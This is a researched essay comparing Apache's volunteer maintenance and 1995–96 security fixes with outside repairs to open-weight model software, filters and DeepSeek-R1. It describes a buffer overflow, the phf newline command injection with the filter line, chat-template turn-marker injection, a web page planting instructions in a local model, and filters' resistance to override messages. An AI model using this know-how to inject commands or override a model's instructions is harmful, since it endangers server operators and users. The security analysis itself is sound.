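Many more people, about 3,060, reported problems. They sent in 3,975 reports, and the 15 most frequent reporters accounted for only 5% of them. Only 591 reports, about one in seven, led to a change in the code or documentation. One or two volunteers went through the new reports, removed the mistaken ones, answered the easy ones and passed anything critical to the mailing list. Without this work, the core developers would have had to search for the useful reports themselves. The archives do not record how many hours it took.

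The developers resolved half of all reports within a day, 75% within 42 days and 90% within 140 days. Only 15% of reports led to a change, so at least 70% of those resolved within a day must have been closed without one, presumably because somebody answered a question or rejected a mistaken report. Fielding and Kaiser, who were close to the project, estimate that a patch for a real problem was usually available within a week, which may be about right for the more important faults. Mockus and colleagues found that problems in the parts of the server that every site needed were resolved much faster than problems in optional features or on particular operating systems.

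Apache's results were worse for faults that users found after release. Mockus and colleagues compared it with four commercial telecommunications projects, counting only reported problems that led to a code change. Apache had 2.64 such defects per 1,000 lines added, while the commercial projects had between 0.1 and 0.7. Apache also had the most defects per change to a file, a measure that avoids favouring long-winded code.

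Part of the reason is that companies have a team test the whole product before it goes on sale. Apache had no such stage, so its users did that testing on live websites. When the researchers also counted the faults that the companies' testers caught, the commercial projects had between 5.7 and 6.9 defects per 1,000 lines. Apache's code was therefore better than what commercial programmers gave their testers, but worse than what customers received. Apache also had far more users, who probably used the program more heavily, so they had more chances to run into its faults.

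### What made the maintenance work

Apache's maintainers depended on the server themselves. If it hung, so did HotWired or the customer sites at Terbush's internet provider. Behlendorf later called the project "an act of self-preservation", and Fielding's first reason for its success was that the users were the developers. Nobody had to pay them for a fix or persuade them that it mattered. Their own needs also help explain why they took longer to repair faults in less common features. Such a community is good at fixing faults that affect its own members, but there is less reason to expect it to fix one that harms only other people.

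They could also read each other's changes. A patch showed which lines it removed and added, so a developer who received one could object before installing it. After CVS began emailing every change to a public list, people outside the core group read the changes too and, according to Mockus and colleagues, often sent useful comments. Members could therefore accept work from people they had never met.

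Testing a patch took little effort. A webmaster could apply it, restart the server and test it on thousands of requests from ordinary visitors in a day. Most faults showed up as a missing image or a dead process, and the webmaster could return to the previous version in minutes. The drawback was the high number of defects after release. This was a reasonable tradeoff for faults that did little damage and were easy to notice, but less so for security holes, which a webmaster might discover only after a break-in.

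None of this would have been enough without the small group that merged the patches. Webmasters had been running the server, reading its code and testing their own patches since 1994, but this produced many incompatible fixes. The CERN server also had public code and users who could read it, but no group took it over. Apache had around 15 people who reviewed the patches, resolved the conflicts and published one version that everyone else could install. Mockus and colleagues suggest that a core group can't grow much beyond that size before its members spend too much time coordinating with each other. The modules reduced some of this coordination because, as Behlendorf (1999) explains in *Open Source as a Business Strategy*, they let the core developers hand large additions, such as support for the programming language Perl, to separate groups.

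Apache survived the loss of important developers, which had stalled NCSA's server. Fielding's list of the group in May 1997 no longer includes Thau, who had designed Apache's architecture, or Skolnick and Robinson, but the group still had 17 members. Fielding and Kaiser claimed that development would continue even if all the core developers left. This seems doubtful, because 15 people made 83% of the changes.

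Drawing general conditions from a single success is risky, as Mockus and colleagues warn. Apache was also lucky to start from the most popular web server just as the number of websites was growing rapidly, which gave it an unusually large pool of skilled users.

Volunteers still maintain Apache in 2026, under a management committee within the Apache Software Foundation, which members of the original group set up in 1999. During a release cycle, a code change still needs three votes in favour and no veto. Apache's share of the web has shrunk a good deal since its peak, but Netcraft's *August 2025 Web Server Survey* (2025) found it running 13.6% of all sites, or about 177 million.

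## Two security holes in the shared server code, 1995 and 1996

Apache and NCSA's later servers both inherited the mistakes in httpd 1.3, two of which let strangers run commands on a webmaster's machine. The emails and advisories about those two are dated, often to the minute, so readers can trace each repair from the person who wrote it into the different versions of the server.

### A buffer that was too small

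On the evening of 13 February 1995, Thomas Lopatic, writing from the University of Munich, told the Bugtraq mailing list that he had found a way to break into his own group's web server. A few hours later, Huddleston (1995), in *NCSA httpd 1.3 exploit script has been posted*, passed Lopatic's message on to a web security mailing list.

When a browser asked for a page, NCSA's server put the name of its public folder in front of the address. To do this, it copied the address into a *buffer*, a fixed-size stretch of memory with room for 256 characters. But the server accepted requests of up to 8,192 characters and never checked whether the address would fit. A longer address ran on into the neighbouring memory, an error called a *buffer overflow*. That memory held the location of the next instruction to carry out, and an attacker could overwrite the location to make the server carry out instructions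 hidden in the address.

Lopatic published a working attack program with his explanation. He wrote it for the ready-made server that NCSA supplied for Hewlett-Packard computers, and he thought it could be adapted to others. This put every unrepaired server at risk, but also gave webmasters a way to test a repair. About nine hours later, Paul Walmsley at the University of Missouri posted a one-line change that made the buffer large enough for the longest request. He was already running the change on his own server, and Lopatic's program no longer worked there.

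That test covered only one fault. Within another day, Hannu Martikka at Nokia had read further in the code and found similar faults, including one in the logging code, where an overlong entry crashed the server.

Official advice also came quickly. On 14 February, CIAC's *Unix NCSA httpd Vulnerability* (1995), an advisory from the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, told webmasters to enlarge all the server's 256-character buffers to 8,192 characters by changing one definition in the code. It also warned that this and other web servers probably had more faults of the same kind. CERT's *NCSA HTTP Daemon for UNIX Vulnerability* (1995) followed on 17 February and recommended the same enlargement first, then a patch to the faulty routine.

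The first step caused problems on busy machines because the definition applied in 154 places and every running copy of the server needed the extra memory. Kevin at Paranoia (1995) complained in *NCSA httpd 1.3* that following CERT's suggestion had crashed his server. NCSA (1995) told webmasters to skip the first step and install only the patch, which replaced four lines of the routine with ten and removed the temporary buffer. NCSA said this "should be sufficient to fix the problem".

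NCSA's patch fixed the fault that Lopatic had first reported. On 24 February, however, he warned Bugtraq that anyone who had installed only that patch was still vulnerable. He named two other routines with the same weakness, one of them in the logging code, and suspected there were more. He suggested cutting overlong requests short as they arrived, so that no later routine would receive more than it could hold, instead of repairing the routines one at a time. He had proposed a rougher version on 14 February, in *Fixing the NCSA HTTPD 1.3* (1995), as a stopgap until an official patch was ready.

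CERT revised its advisory on 15 March, almost three weeks after this warning. It replaced the harmful first step with NCSA's text, including the assurance that the patch should be sufficient. That assurance was still there when CERT last revised the advisory in September 1997. A webmaster who relied on the advisory would have installed a real fix but had no reason to look for the other two holes.

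NCSA knew about the holes. On 13 April, Powers (1995) explained in *re:ncsa security problems* that the first patch had taken a one-person server team two days. NCSA had since received reports of two more holes. The team had grown to five, but three of them were at a conference in Germany, and official patches had to wait for the project lead's approval. Powers, who worked on Mosaic and not on the server, had been forwarding suggested patches in the meantime. He defended the delay by saying that a hasty patch might break something else or not fully close the hole.

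This worry was reasonable, since the February patch had left other holes open. Rob McCool, the server's original author, was less patient in a reply the same day. He said that by his last months at NCSA even he no longer understood much of his own code, which contained about four comments. He blamed poor design decisions and heavy pressure, and said he had spent most of his time answering more than 100 emails a day from people setting up servers. He hoped NCSA would test its security work much more thoroughly, and he was glad to see the Apache group "picking up the torch".

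### Where else the fault was

The Apache Group formed in the same month that the overflow became public. It is unclear whether the hole helped bring the volunteers together, but the repairs for it are a good example of the duplicated work that Thau complained about on 28 February. By then webmasters could choose from at least four: Walmsley's one-line change, the general enlargement of buffers, NCSA's patch and Lopatic's limit on requests. These overlapped, one of them could bring down a busy server, and nobody outside NCSA was responsible for combining them.

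The fix was almost certainly among Apache's first patches. CERT, which contributed to version 0.2, had published its patch for the same server a month earlier. Apache's change log does not list what each contributor supplied, so CERT may have been credited for something else, but this seems unlikely. Version 0.3, released six days later, included work by Carlos Varela, one of three people CERT thanked for help with the advisory. The log does not show whether these early versions also fixed the other overflows.

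Thau's redesign that summer dealt with the cause by replacing the fixed-size buffers in much of the old code with memory that the server set aside as each request needed it. This was closer to Lopatic's approach than to NCSA's, because it protected routines that nobody had yet examined. It did not protect all of them, and Apache's developers were still removing fixed-length buffers in version 1.0.2 and fixed several more possible overflows in the release after 1.2.4.

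One of those later repairs had to be carried between two versions that had diverged. The developers had cleaned up a module in the code for version 1.3, then brought the changes back to 1.2, which most sites were presumably still running. Version 1.3 was indented differently, so a comparison of the old and new 1.2 files showed many changed lines that didn't affect the program, which made the fix tedious but still possible to review. The developers therefore told readers in the change log to compare the repaired file with the one in a 1.3 test version, which would leave fewer lines to check.

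People also checked the CERN server. On 15 February Bernhard Schneck, a user in Munich, reported that its error-message routines copied text into fixed buffers without checking the length. He thought the routines were probably harmless because no text from a visitor seemed to reach them. Hallam-Baker replied from CERN that he had looked at the same lines some time before and reached the same conclusion. He added that the program was so long that rewriting it would be quicker than checking every part fully.

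Christopher Davis, another Bugtraq reader, knew of no bugs in CERN's server, but this did not reassure him. His measurements, quoted by Robert Haas, put NCSA's source code at 195 kilobytes, CERN's server at 610 and its library at another 1,406. CERN's code could have a tenth as many bugs per kilobyte as NCSA's and still have more in total. Davis admitted that file size is a crude measure, and McCool thought CERN's code was the more stable of the two. A fair conclusion is that, in February 1995, nobody had read all of the CERN server's code or found an overflow in it that an attacker could use.

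Davis also mentioned wn, a smaller web server that had the same problem as NCSA's until version 0.98. The CERN and wn servers were separate programs, so the Apache Group's shared directory did not help their users. Those users depended on somebody noticing that a fault in one program might also exist in another.

### One missing character

The second hole was in code that NCSA and Apache still shared a year after the split. Both distributed their servers with example programs for webmasters to copy. One of these programs, phf, let visitors look people up in an electronic phone book through a web form.

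phf took what the visitor had typed, added it to a command and handed the result to the *shell*, the part of the operating system that carries out typed commands. This is dangerous, because some characters have a special meaning there. A semicolon, for example, ends one command and starts another, so a visitor who typed a name, a semicolon and a second command could have had both carried out. To prevent this, phf first passed the text through a filter that put a backslash in front of every character on a list, which told the shell to treat it as ordinary text.

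The list did not include the newline, the invisible character that ends a line. The shell treats it much like a semicolon, so whatever followed a newline ran as a separate command with the web server's permissions. The repair, as given by CERT (1996), was to add it to the end of the list. Programmers write a newline as a backslash followed by the letter n:

```
before:  ind("&;`'\"|*?~<>^()[]{}$\\",cmd[x])
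after:   ind("&;`'\"|*?~<>^()[]{}$\\\n",cmd[x])
```

Almost any programmer could check this change in a minute, and an attacker could see from it which character to send.

The mistake was probably older than Apache. CERT's *phf CGI Script fails to guard against newline characters* (2001) reprints part of phf's source, including the comment "RM 2/22/94 oops" just above one of the calls to the filter. The initials are presumably McCool's. He seems to have noticed in February 1994 that he had forgotten to filter one of the fields, and added the call without noticing that the filter didn't catch newlines. Anyone could read the filter's list of characters for two years, and apparently nobody reported the omission.

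Jennifer Myers, a postdoctoral fellow at Northwestern University, described the hole and how to fix it on Bugtraq on 5 February 1996. IBM's emergency response service issued an alert on 26 February, and Australia's response team issued an advisory on 14 March, which CERT reprinted. By then NCSA had a repaired copy of the file in a test version of its server, 1.5.1b3. Apache's developers said only that they intended to fix the hole in a future release. The advisory suggested that Apache users could meanwhile take the repaired file from NCSA's test version, which should be compatible.

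So NCSA's repair also worked in Apache, even though Thau had rewritten much of the server in between. Both servers had inherited the fault from the same code, and the file of helper routines had changed so little that users could copy it from one project to the other without waiting for either to make a release.

The advisory wrongly said that the vulnerability was only in example programs that used the filter, not in the server itself. Ken Bell, of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, discovered that the server's own source contained an identical copy of the filter, in a file with the same name in a different folder. IBM-ERS (1996) published this on 16 April, and CERT added it to its advisory the next day. A webmaster who had deleted phf in March still had the faulty filter in the running server. *vulnphf* (Briggs, 2000), a later entry in a vulnerability collection at the University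 of California, Davis, tells Apache's users to change the line in both files.

By 16 April, NCSA's users could install version 1.5.1, which no longer had the hole. Apache's users still had to edit the line themselves, at around line 430 of the file, and rebuild the server. A release with the fix followed soon afterwards. FreeBSD's *apache httpd meta-character escaping* (1996), an advisory from a project that distributes a free operating system, says that Apache 1.0.5 fixed the hole and that FreeBSD updated its own packaged copy on 21 April. It also warns that CERT's advisory was incomplete.

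People could download a repaired Apache about eleven weeks after Myers's message. Fielding and Kaiser's estimate of a week for most patches could still be right, because Myers had published the solution on the first day. The delay was in getting a one-character change into an official release, and Apache was slower to do this than the project it had forked from and overtaken. The developers may have waited because they did not depend on phf for their own sites, though the surviving advisories contain no explanation.

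In the third test version of 1.1, Apache's developers removed all the source code for example programs and many of the programs themselves, because of the security holes and because, as they put it, "we could no longer support them". This was probably the better remedy, since a small group can't maintain code that its members don't use. But the removal protected only new installations, and version 1.1 was still unfinished at the end of May, when Apache Week listed 1.0.5 as the stable release.

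### Attacks after the repair

Installing a new version of Apache or NCSA httpd did not necessarily make a site safe from phf. phf was a separate program in its own folder, and the installation might leave it unchanged. Some sites had acquired phf automatically when they first set up their server, and a webmaster who switched between the two servers could easily keep the old folder with phf still in it. CERT therefore advised webmasters to remove phf, or to rebuild it with the corrected filter and reinstall it.

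Many people did neither. In September 1996 Derek Gottfrid, answering a question about phf on the web security list, wrote that the attack was well known and documented but that many people did not realise they were running the program. In February 1997, a year after the first report, CERT said that attackers were still exploiting the hole. In a 2001 note, CERT described phf as "widely exploited in 1996 and 1997".

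None of these sources gives the number of attacks or vulnerable sites, so the share of webmasters who had installed the repair by a given date is unknown. CERT also heard mostly from people with problems. But its staff had no obvious reason to keep warning about a hole that had disappeared, and they issued three warnings over about sixteen months, so the repair probably hadn't reached nearly everyone.

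Webmasters had faced a different obstacle with the 1995 overflow. Those who had compiled the server themselves could apply NCSA's patch and rebuild it, but those who used a ready-made copy had to download a new one. NCSA promised to correct the source code of its older releases too, but not to produce ready-made copies of them. Anyone who wanted to keep an older version but didn't know how to compile it could therefore get the fix only by moving to a newer one. FreeBSD's packages made this easier for Apache's users in 1996, because one volunteer project rebuilt the server for all of them.

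In February 1997, CERT warned about another example program, nph-test-cgi, which let visitors list files they were not supposed to see. The advisory printed differing replies from the makers of several servers. NCSA answered that its test programs were never meant to stay on a working server and that webmasters should remove them. Apache's latest version no longer contained the program, but it contained a similar one with the same fault, switched off by default. Behlendorf closed that hole in a test version of Apache 1.2, so for a time the branch that the developers recommended to ordinary users lacked the repair.

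Two derivatives of Apache avoided the problem because they had not copied the example programs. Apache-SSL, which added encryption, consisted only of patches to Apache and so contained no examples of its own. Stronghold, a commercial version, did not install any. A fork inherits faults only in the parts it copies, which is a reason to copy as little as possible.

### Webmasters who changed the server themselves

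Webmasters also wanted different things from the server's security, which affects how easily one fix can serve them all. Franke and von Hippel (2003), in *Satisfying Heterogeneous User Needs via Innovation Toolkits*, asked 131 Apache webmasters about 45 security functions. The webmasters' needs varied so much that no single version was likely to suit everyone. For instance, a shop that takes card payments needs different protection from a university department that wants to keep a few pages private.

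Of these webmasters, 25 (19.1%) had written their own code to get what they needed, and 56 (42.7%) ran the standard version. Skilled users who had customised the server were more satisfied with its security functions than those who had not. This supports the case for publishing source code, since a company selling only a finished program could hardly have met all of these needs. The difference in satisfaction doesn't prove that customising caused it, because webmasters skilled enough to change the server may also have been better at running it.

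Response rates were low, so the percentages are a poor guide to Apache's users in general. People who answer questions about 45 security functions are probably more interested in security than most users, and more likely to have written code. The share of all webmasters who ran the standard version was therefore probably higher than 42.7%.

Customising a server makes it harder to maintain, which satisfaction scores do not measure. A webmaster who has changed the server's code can't simply replace it with the next release, although Apache's modules made upgrading easier for those who could keep their additions out of the core. The survey also measured webmasters' satisfaction and did not test whether their servers were secure, so a webmaster who had forgotten about phf could still have given the server full marks.

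## Fixes to the software and filters around a model

A file of weights does nothing until other software loads it. Much of that software is ordinary code or plain text, so people can repair it much as Apache's volunteers repaired a web server.

Suppose a reader types a question to the town library's model. The *runtime*, the program that loads the weights and does the calculations, first inserts the question into a *chat template*, a short text file that marks where the library's instructions end and the reader's words begin. A *tokenizer* then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number, because the model only works with numbers. The model generates its answer one token at a time until it produces a special token that marks the end. The library may also run a *filter*, a separate model that checks the questions, the answers or both.

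### Unsloth's corrections to Phi-4

In January 2025, people trying Phi-4, a new Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, found stray markers at the end of its answers. Daniel and Michael Han, who maintain a free fine-tuning toolkit called Unsloth, traced the problem to the files Microsoft had published with the weights. They explained the faults on 10 January in Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) and released corrected files.

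Phi-4's tokenizer used a single special token to mark the beginning and end of a text and to fill empty space. The end marker should have been the separate token that closes a turn in a conversation. Because of this mistake, both tokens could appear as text in an answer.

The shared token caused more trouble in fine-tuning. Training programs pad short examples to the same length, then ignore the padding when they calculate the model's errors. Because one token served as both padding and end marker, the programs ignored the end marker too, so a fine-tuned model might never learn to stop writing. The Hans gave padding its own token. They also corrected the template, which always opened a new turn for the model even when the runtime had not requested one.

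The faults were real. Willison writes in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he recognised the stray markers from his own experiments. How much the corrections improved the answers is less clear. Unsloth reported that its version matched or beat Microsoft's on a public leaderboard, but Unsloth had also rearranged the model's internal layout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections. Microsoft adopted the corrections in the official model, according to a user who linked to the change in *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a discussion on Hugging Face.

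Some chat template faults are mostly a nuisance, such as those that keep a model from stopping, but others affect security. If a user types the marker that opens a new turn, a poorly written template may cause the model to treat the rest of the message as the operator's instructions. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, a community version for OpenAI's gpt-oss, checks for this. It combines corrections from Unsloth and ggml-org, the group behind the runtime llama.cpp, and adds some of its own, much as the first Apache server combined other people's patches.

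Template corrections are also easy to review. When Daniel Han (danielhanchen on Hugging Face) corrected another maker's template, the site marked the new line with a plus sign. In *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list*, a user proposed deleting one option from OpenAI's template and included before-and-after test scores that others could try to reproduce. It is unclear whether OpenAI accepted the proposal.

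These corrections don't carry over to the next model, which comes with its own files. Before Phi-4, the Hans had worked on faults in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They were still doing this work in 2026, when Unsloth's *v0.1.48 beta* included an improved template for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The corrections also don't reach existing derivatives automatically, because each derivative has its own copy of the tokenizer and template, which somebody has to replace.

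### A memory leak in Ollama

Runtimes can have more dangerous faults because they accept files and requests from other people. Ollama, a free runtime for using models on one's own machines, can convert the numbers in an uploaded model file to another format. The file includes a count of these numbers, but Ollama did not check the count against the amount of data in the file.

An attacker could therefore upload a small file labelled as containing a million numbers. Ollama would read past the end of the data into neighbouring memory and save the contents as part of the new model. The attacker could then tell Ollama to send that model to another server. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, reports that the stolen memory might contain other users' questions, passwords or access keys. The 1995 overflow in NCSA's server also came from a failure to check a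 length, and the remedy was similar. Ollama now compares the stated size with the real one before it converts anything.

Cyera's timeline shows that the repair came fairly quickly but the public warning did not:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 25 February | Ollama acknowledges it and shares a fix, which Cyera confirms |
| 26 February | Cyera warns that users won't know an update is urgent unless Ollama labels it as a security fix |
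| 2 March | Cyera asks MITRE, which handles entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for an entry |
| 28 April | Echo, another organisation that can issue entries, assigns one after MITRE has not resolved the request |
| 1 May | The entry becomes public |

Ollama took 23 days to produce the fix, and the catalogue entry appeared 65 days later. The first safe version is 0.17.1, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). Attackers could study the repair once it was in Ollama's public code, while users waiting for a security notice had no reason to update quickly.

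Cyera estimated in its advisory that about 300,000 Ollama servers, patched or unpatched, were reachable from the internet. That is much higher than other scans have found on any one day. By June 2026, Bitsight's *CVE-2026-7482 Details* listed 1,233 observations of the flaw in the United States, or 32.92% of its total, which implies about 3,750 worldwide. Both figures exclude the many copies of Ollama that are not reachable from the internet.

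### Servers that stay on old versions

The best evidence on whether fixes reach Ollama's users comes from earlier flaws. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and recorded the Ollama version on each server they could reach. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, but 16,059 on the last day. Cyera's figure of 300,000 may therefore be closer to a running total than to the number of servers online at once.

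For each of five flaws, Xu and colleagues took the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end of the study. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, and 30% to 65% had disappeared. Between 882 and 1,796 new addresses had appeared with versions that still lacked the fix.

The proportion of vulnerable servers can nevertheless fall quickly. In the two months after Ollama fixed a flaw that let strangers bypass a login check, the share of servers on older versions fell from 61% to 41%. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to old servers going offline and new ones starting with a recent version. But the share on versions vulnerable to Probllama, a 2024 flaw that let attackers run commands on the server, rose from 7.88% to 9.27%. LeakIX, another company that scans the internet, reported a similar share in *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), with the flaw present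 in about 1,000 of 12,269 servers.

These figures probably understate how often Ollama's users upgrade. The researchers tracked addresses rather than machines, so a server that upgraded and came back at a new address would count as having disappeared. People who leave a server open to the internet are also probably less careful than the average user. Even so, an upgrade rate below 3% suggests that installing fixes is at least as big an obstacle as it was for webmasters in the 1990s.

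A safer default could protect people who never upgrade by keeping strangers out. A normal installation of Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, according to Xu and colleagues, although Cyera says otherwise. The official package for Docker, a widely used system for running software on servers, opens Ollama to the network and has no built-in password.

LeakIX reports that users have been asking for a built-in password check in Ollama since October 2023. In September 2024 Ollama's founder turned down a contributor's working code and recommended putting a separate program in front of Ollama to check passwords. He later explained that users need many different login arrangements. This is a reasonable argument for keeping Ollama simple, but thousands of open servers suggest that many people don't take the extra step. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*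 (2026) reports that a November scan by the security company Rapid7 found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of 7,675 open servers.

Webmasters built Apache after NCSA ignored their patches. Ollama's users could also build a replacement, but they have less need to while Ollama's own team keeps fixing most faults. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported more than 16,100 forks on GitHub, which hosts Ollama's code. GitHub counts any copy that a user makes with one click as a fork, so this number is weak evidence of how many versions are maintained.

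New faults keep appearing. In August, The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) described how a web page could exploit the way NVIDIA's NemoClaw software set up Ollama on Windows and plant lasting instructions in a local model, changing its behaviour without altering its weights. On 26 November the public catalogue listed a critical flaw in llama.cpp that could let attackers run their own code, according to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), and a fixed build was already available.

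### Filters with written rules

Older filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, learned a fixed list of harms in training and can't adapt to an operator's own rules, as *LPG* (2026) explains. Changing what they detect usually requires collecting new examples and retraining the filters.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, instead takes a written policy from the operator along with each conversation and reasons about whether the conversation breaks the policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested it with the policy in the developer's part of the prompt and the conversation in the user's part. OpenAI trained the filter to apply whatever policy it receives, so the operator can change the rules by editing the text.

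For example, the town library might discover that its model sometimes gives the adult dose of a medicine to a parent asking about a child. It could add half a sentence to its policy:

```
before:  Flag answers that tell a reader to stop taking a medicine.
after:   Flag answers that tell a reader to stop taking a medicine,
         or that give an adult dose in reply to a question about a child.
```

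The new rule would apply from the next question onward. Other libraries could read it, copy it and argue about its wording, which makes it the closest thing in this field to a patch for a web server. But reading the rule doesn't show how the filter will apply it, because that depends on the filter's weights. The library still has to test the new rule on a set of past answers and count the mistakes.

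There will be quite a few fixes to the software and filters around open-weight models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger of these two filters was 46.3% accurate on an internal test and the smaller was 43.6% accurate. OpenAI's private filter scored 52.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI built the larger filter from, scored 32.5%.

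These numbers come from a strict test. OpenAI gave the filter several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. A filter that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time would get all ten right in about 48% of cases, assuming its mistakes were independent. On two public collections of messages, gpt-oss-safeguard had F1 scores of 79% to 83%, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

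OpenAI names two weaknesses of gpt-oss-safeguard. A filter trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate, and gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. It may also be vulnerable to messages that try to override its instructions, which people have good reason to write if they want to get past a filter. In a chat test where a user's message tried to override a standing instruction, the smaller version resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it came from. This is only weak evidence about how it handles such messages when classifying them, because OpenAI doesn't recommend using it for chat.

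### Who contributes to ROOST

OpenAI developed the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that builds and maintains free safety software. OpenAI, Google, Discord and the games company Roblox founded it in February 2025 with $27 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Its tools include Osprey, which detects abuse using rules that operators write, and Coop, which helps human moderators review cases. ROOST lists Discord, Bluesky and Matrix as users of Osprey. These organisations depend on the software themselves, as Apache's webmasters did.

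ROOST also runs a Model Community, where people who use open safety models share their experience with the makers. Zentropi added CoPE-B-A4B in May 2026, a policy-reading filter that ROOST describes as fast and cheap to run. In October, Musubi added PolicyLM-1.7B. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) reports that it scores a message against several categories at once and is quick enough for live chat. Roblox's contributions include filters for personal information and voice chat.

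Zentropi and Musubi built separate filters to address a weakness that OpenAI had admitted, rather than improving gpt-oss-safeguard. Each company still controls its own weights. Outsiders mostly contribute policies, test results and complaints. OpenAI has committed in its model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, to taking in community feedback, but it is not clear that this has led to a new version. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) used the gpt-oss-safeguard models from 2025 when it compared current open filters in November.

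One major advantage of separate filters over safety training inside a model is that the library can fine-tune its model or replace it with a newer one without changing the filter or its policy. It can also give the same policy to a different filter, although the two filters may apply it differently. In October, ROOST and Musubi held a workshop where people could run their own policies on several models to find such differences.

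Some of the tools around ROOST are not open to everyone. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material that works with Coop. It is free, but only for approved organisations that can review and report what it finds, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). That restriction is sensible for such material, but it prevents outsiders from maintaining the classifier independently.

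### Running a model without the filter

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use a filter. gpt-oss works without gpt-oss-safeguard, which is a separate download. The checks in the improved gpt-oss template are on by default, but they have a setting that turns them off.

Someone who leaves out the filter may still want other repairs. In *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a user told the publisher of a Phi-4 derivative with its safeguards removed that Microsoft had adopted Unsloth's corrections, and asked the publisher to add them too. The publisher did, but had not yet checked that they worked.

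## Corrected versions of DeepSeek-R1 made by other companies

Anyone can edit a chat template or a filter's policy in a text editor, but fixing a fault in the weights usually requires further training. The closest parallel to an outsider's patch for a very large model is the corrected versions of R1 that other companies made. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence and explicitly allows people to train other models from it. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and at its release it performed about as well as o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model.

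Users found that R1 avoided questions about Chinese politics and was too willing to help with dangerous requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and found some evidence that it was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's inherent safety as moderate, similar to a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The rating is higher when R1 runs with DeepSeek's risk control system, but that system is separate from the model and is not included with the weights.

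### Questions about China

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of cases and gave a stock answer favourable to China in the rest. For example, according to Ollama's *r1-1776* page, when someone asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 ignored the question and recited the Chinese government's position on Taiwan.

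Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1 but said it could not until it had dealt with the model's bias and censorship, eWeek reported. In February 2025 the company published a corrected version called R1 1776. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the team made it. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and the team built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages. The team then used the classifier to select 40,000 prompts, produced a factual answer to each with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results.

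Perplexity then tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, with people and AI models judging whether it evaded the question. Perplexity says in *R1 1776* that the new version answers such questions and is as good as the original at maths and reasoning. Naseh and colleagues confirmed the first claim when they found that R1 1776 did not censor any of their 10,030 questions.

The new answers were not always accurate, though. The researchers had two OpenAI models compare R1 1776's answers to 600 of the questions with those the original R1 gave after they bypassed its censorship. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1 as more factual in 58% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 rated both claims as false.

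AI judges make mistakes, and comparing two answers doesn't show how many errors either contains. Still, Perplexity's training plausibly made the model more likely to discuss these subjects without teaching it more about them. A user might be worse off with a confident false biography than with an obvious refusal.

### Refusals that returned after compression

The published weights of R1 1776 use 16 bits for each number. Many operators compress models to 8 bits per number, which halves the memory needed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared compressed and uncompressed copies of a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. The compressed copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the uncompressed copy refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed copy apologised, while the uncompressed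 copy described the protests and the crackdown.

Perplexity's own paid service had the same problem. One of its engineers confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model during development but was running the compressed one for customers. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April, about seven weeks after the release.

It is unclear how common such failures are. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model censored only 0.15% of their questions, while Rager and colleagues found that it refused a wide range of political topics, so they disagree about how much there was to correct. But the difference between two copies of the same corrected model is hard to explain except by compression. TensorBlock describes the 8-bit version in *r1-1776-GGUF*, its set of compressed copies of the full-size model, as having "extremely low quality loss". That may well be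 true of the model's general ability, but it is not evidence that Perplexity's correction survived.

Outsiders found the fault and Perplexity repaired it, much as Apache's users reported problems to its developers. However, Perplexity repaired only its own service, so anyone else with a compressed copy of the model still had to test that copy.

### Dangerous requests

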